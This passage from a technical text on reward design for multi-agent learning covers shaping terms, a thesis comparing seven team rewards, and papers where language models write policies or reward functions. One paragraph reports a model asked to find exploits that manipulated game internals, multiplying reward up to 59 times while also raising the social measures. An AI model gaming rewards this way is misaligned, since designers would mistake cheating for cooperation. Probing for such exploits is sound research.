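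In the Stag Hunt where two hare hunters get 2 each, if the stag and the hares live in different places, agents that begin by choosing at random tend to drift towards the hares. If a high potential near the stag leads both agents to expect 5 there and nothing from a hare, both go to the stag and get 4 each. Their estimates fall from 5 towards 4, but they stay because an agent that switched to a hare would get only 3. A high potential near the hares would have pushed both agents towards the hares instead. Hunting the stag together and both hunting hares are equilibria with or without the shaping.

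### Checking the distance term

The predators' distance term looks like potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -0.5\,d$. That potential would give an extra reward of $0.5\,(d - \gamma d')$, whereas Dai and colleagues use $0.5\,(d - d')$. The two agree only at $\gamma = 1$, but the paper's model requires $\gamma < 1$.

The table shows the difference for a predator that starts two moves from a prey and never catches it. It gives the discounted total of the distance term at $\gamma = 0.9$, the value the paper uses in another task.

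| Behaviour | Term as published | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 1 |
| Take one step closer, then stand still | 0.5 | 1 |

The potential-based term gives both predators the same total, as it should, since neither catches anything. The published term gives a higher total to the predator that moves closer. It equals the potential-based term minus $0.5\,(1-\gamma)\,d'$, an implicit penalty at each step of 0.05 times the predator's distance, in moves, from the nearest prey.

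That charge can make catching prey lower a predator's return. Suppose one predator stands beside one of two prey, and the time penalty applies at every step regardless of what happens. Catching the nearby prey makes the distant one the nearest. If the two prey are 11 or more moves apart, the predator gets a higher return by standing beside the first forever than by catching both. Multiplying the new distance by $\gamma$ removes the problem.

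Even without discounting, the published term meets the condition only if the program adjusts the reward in the final step when it stops the hunt with prey left. A predator four moves from the nearest prey, for example, has by then received 2 less than it would have on a prey's square, and the adjustment has to cancel this difference. The program also has to keep the deduction that follows a capture, when the distance jumps to that of the next prey. Without this deduction, which a programmer might remove because it seems to punish success, the predator earns extra reward for every new approach.

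### What to test after training

Calculations like these assume agents that find the best policy. Learners often do not, so a designer also has to experiment. Besides comparing the agents' return with that of the intended behaviour, as described earlier, the designer can run tests for behaviour that one training run in one setting would not reveal:

- Change one term at a time and train each version several times. If several terms change together, nobody can tell which one mattered.
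- Change the number of agents. Because of crowding and diluted team rewards, a reward that works for two agents can fail for ten.
- Change the food supply. Agents may be peaceful only because food is plentiful, as in Gathering.
- Train for longer. More training can cure unwanted behaviour, as it did for the wolves, or bring out new exploits, as in hide-and-seek.
- Swap partners. Agents that learned together may depend on each other's habits, which a high return with the usual partners would hide.
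- Record behaviour as well as return. Two teams can earn the same return in very different ways.

The four social measures described earlier cover part of the last point. They suit games about food, but a designer has to add measures for other possible failures, such as deaths, idle agents or attacks on neighbours.

### Seven rewards for one team

Ševčík (2026) ran several of these tests on one game in *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis from Brno. The game is Knights, Archers and Zombies, in which two knights and two archers defend the bottom of the screen against descending zombies. An episode ends when a zombie gets through, when all four agents are dead or after 900 steps. Ševčík added bosses, enemies that grow stronger over time, and zombies with shields that only knights can break.

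All seven reward functions pay an agent 1 for killing an ordinary zombie, 1.5 for a shielded one, 0.75 for breaking a shield and 3 for a boss. Six of the functions change how these rewards are shared or add further terms. Ševčík trained agents five times on each function with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose value estimates draw on all agents' observations during training. Knights shared one network and archers another. The table gives the average episode length in steps, with the standard deviation over the five runs. The last column gives results for teams trained under a changed rule that let archers break shields too.

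| Reward | Change to the basic reward | Original rule | Archers break shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | small reward for staying alive; survivors lose 2 when a teammate dies | 701 ± 6 | 573 ± 57 |
| Shared | half of each kill reward goes to all who attacked in that step | 609 ± 64 | 668 ± 56 |
| Coalition | teammates within 200 pixels share a bonus for each kill | 583 ± 23 | 634 ± 27 |
| Baseline | none | 556 ± 28 | 572 ± 30 |
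| Egalitarian | penalty for unequal experience points; bonus when the weakest agent kills | 553 ± 32 | 552 ± 37 |
| Zero-sum | the killer gains a bonus that its teammates pay for | 534 ± 81 | 540 ± 64 |
| Territorial | bonus for kills in one's own half; small penalty for leaving it | 432 ± 63 | 525 ± 73 |

The survival reward did best under the original rule, but that rule measures episode length, which is close to what the survival reward is given for. The other six rewards are given mainly for kills, so the measure favours the survival reward. The next five rewards in the ranking differ by about as much as results vary between training runs, so their order is uncertain.

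The thesis also did not separately test the two parts of the survival reward, a per-step reward and a penalty of 2. Each agent earns 0.025 per step while all four are alive. A teammate's death lowers this by a quarter, which reduces a survivor's discounted return by at most 0.625 at the thesis's discount factor of 0.99. The penalty is more than three times as large, so it probably accounts for most of the survival reward's effect.

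The teams' behaviour differed more clearly than their results. Survival teams placed the knights in front and the archers behind. Coalition teams stayed in a tight mixed group, which their bonus rewarded. Territorial teams kept to their halves at first, but shielded zombies appeared on both sides, so the knights had to cross over to deal with them. The egalitarian reward made experience more equal among surviving agents, but the archers on that team spent less time alive than those on any other team.

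Some intuitive signs of teamwork were misleading. Across all runs, teams whose members often attacked the same enemy had shorter episodes (rank correlation −0.80), but among runs with the same reward the correlation was only −0.12. The frequency of joint attacks therefore mostly reflected which reward a team had trained with, and was of little use for predicting how well a particular team would do.

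Ševčík removed one agent at a time to find out which ones mattered. Removing a knight shortened episodes by 122 to 451 steps, depending on the reward, while removing an archer shortened them by 2 to 80. Losing a knight affected the survival team most.

He also paired the archers of one team with the knights of another. Of 42 such combinations, 41 did worse than the average of the two original teams, because archers and knights trained under a given reward had learned to rely on a particular kind of partner. The worst pairing, survival archers with territorial knights, lasted less than half as long as the average of its two original teams.

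When the rules changed so that archers could break shields, the survival reward fell from first place to third, almost level with the baseline, and the shared reward ranked first. Changing the learner had a similar effect. Teams trained with the survival reward lasted only about 505 to 510 steps when each agent had its own network or all four used the same one. A ranking of rewards therefore holds only for the rules and learners tested.

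The thesis covers one game, four agents and one learning algorithm, with a single setting for each reward. It does not show how large any bonus or penalty should be.

### Language models that write policies

Behavioural measures can also guide corrections. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (March 2026), Gallego asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write policies as Python programs for Gathering and Cleanup. Ten agents ran the same program. After each test, the model received feedback and revised its program, three times in all.

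In one condition, the feedback was the average reward per agent. In the other, it also included efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. The model was told to maximise reward in both conditions. The table shows efficiency, the total reward of all agents per step, averaged over three independent runs with five test games each.

| Game and model | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
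|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The measures made a clear difference only in Cleanup, and Gallego attributes this to what he calls feedback aliasing. A low reward can mean that too few agents clean the river or that too many clean and too few harvest, and the reward alone does not distinguish the two. Low sustainability points to too little cleaning, and low equality points to too much, because the cleaners end up with less reward. In the programs Gallego examined, reward-only feedback led to four fixed cleaners, while feedback that included the measures led to a number of cleaners that rose with the amount of waste.

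Efficiency is the average reward in different units, so any new information came from the other three measures and their definitions. Peace was defined so that a higher value meant less aggression, which may also have been a hint about the desired behaviour. In Gathering, a program written with the fuller feedback never attacked, while one written with only reward as feedback spent time chasing and tagging rivals.

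With three runs per condition, the evidence is thin, and the ranges of results overlap even in Cleanup. The equality measure is also hard to interpret in Cleanup, because cleaning lowers an agent's reward by 1 in this version. Returns can therefore be negative, and in one case the measure fell to −15.9. The set-up also removes much of the social dilemma, so the results concern coordination more than the control of selfish agents. All ten agents run the same program, and the model is given their average reward, which doesn't favour a program that exploits other agents.

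Gallego found no sign that the models exploited flaws in the games during these runs. He then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for exploits, and it found five. The programs had direct access to the game's internal data, so they could move an agent onto an apple, permanently remove rivals or clear the river without cleaning it. The exploits multiplied rewards by up to 59 and also improved the social measures, so a designer who relied on those measures would have mistaken the cheating for cooperation. It is still unclear whether a model would cheat this way unprompted.

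### Language models that write rewards

Language models can also write the reward function itself, while ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agents. Urgun and Gungor tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The model wrote four candidate rewards in each of two rounds. The researchers trained agents with each candidate and kept the one that led to the most deliveries, regardless of which intermediate steps it rewarded. On one ring-shaped layout, agents trained with only the game's own delivery reward made 0.15 deliveries per episode, while those trained with the selected reward made 7.65. Deliveries the game rejected as invalid fell from 11.3 to 0.85.

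Between rounds, the model also received figures on how evenly the extra reward was split between the two cooks, whether both tended to receive it at the same time, and how closely their actions depended on each other. These figures helped it revise the rewards but played no part in the selection. They can show that one cook gets all the extra reward, but not what the cooks do wrong. Closely linked actions may also just mean that both cooks are reacting to the same situation.

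In *GARDEN*, Urgun (October 2026) gave the model more freedom to investigate by letting it read the game's code, examine recorded episodes and train agents on draft rewards. The model wrote one reward for several Overcooked kitchens and another for several battles in SMAX, a game modelled on the StarCraft benchmark. Urgun then used these rewards to train new agents in kitchens and battles that the model had not seen.

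| Unseen setting | Default reward | Reward written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, two kitchens | 100% of default | 158% and 153% of default |
| SMAX, 10 marines against 11 | 27% of battles won | 96% |
| SMAX, 10 random units a side | 75% of battles won | 84% |

Each result is an average of ten training runs, but each reward came from a single search, so another search might do better or worse. Urgun had also looked at one of the two SMAX battles in pilot tests. In Overcooked, the default shaping stayed constant throughout training, whereas the software's usual settings reduce it over time, so the comparison may make the new reward look better than it is.

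Watching the agents helped the model find problems that the return didn't show. In one kitchen, the agents had left the second pot empty in all eight recorded episodes. After the model revised the reward, average deliveries rose from nine to twelve. In a SMAX battle, agents trained on an early draft won only 22 of 256 games. The model examined their missed chances to fire, removed the penalty on each unit for its own death, and changed several other terms. Agents trained on the new draft won 238. The death penalties may have made the units too cautious, but because the model changed several terms at once, the result doesn't show that they caused the losses.

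Neither paper reports a separate test for unwanted behaviour. Selecting rewards by the original task's return gives some protection, because agents that collect bonuses instead of delivering soup score badly. This selection cannot detect harm that the task reward does not measure. In SMAX, a team wins if it kills every enemy and at least one of its own units survives. A reward that taught ten marines to sacrifice nine would pass the selection as easily as one that kept all ten alive, unless someone also counted the survivors.
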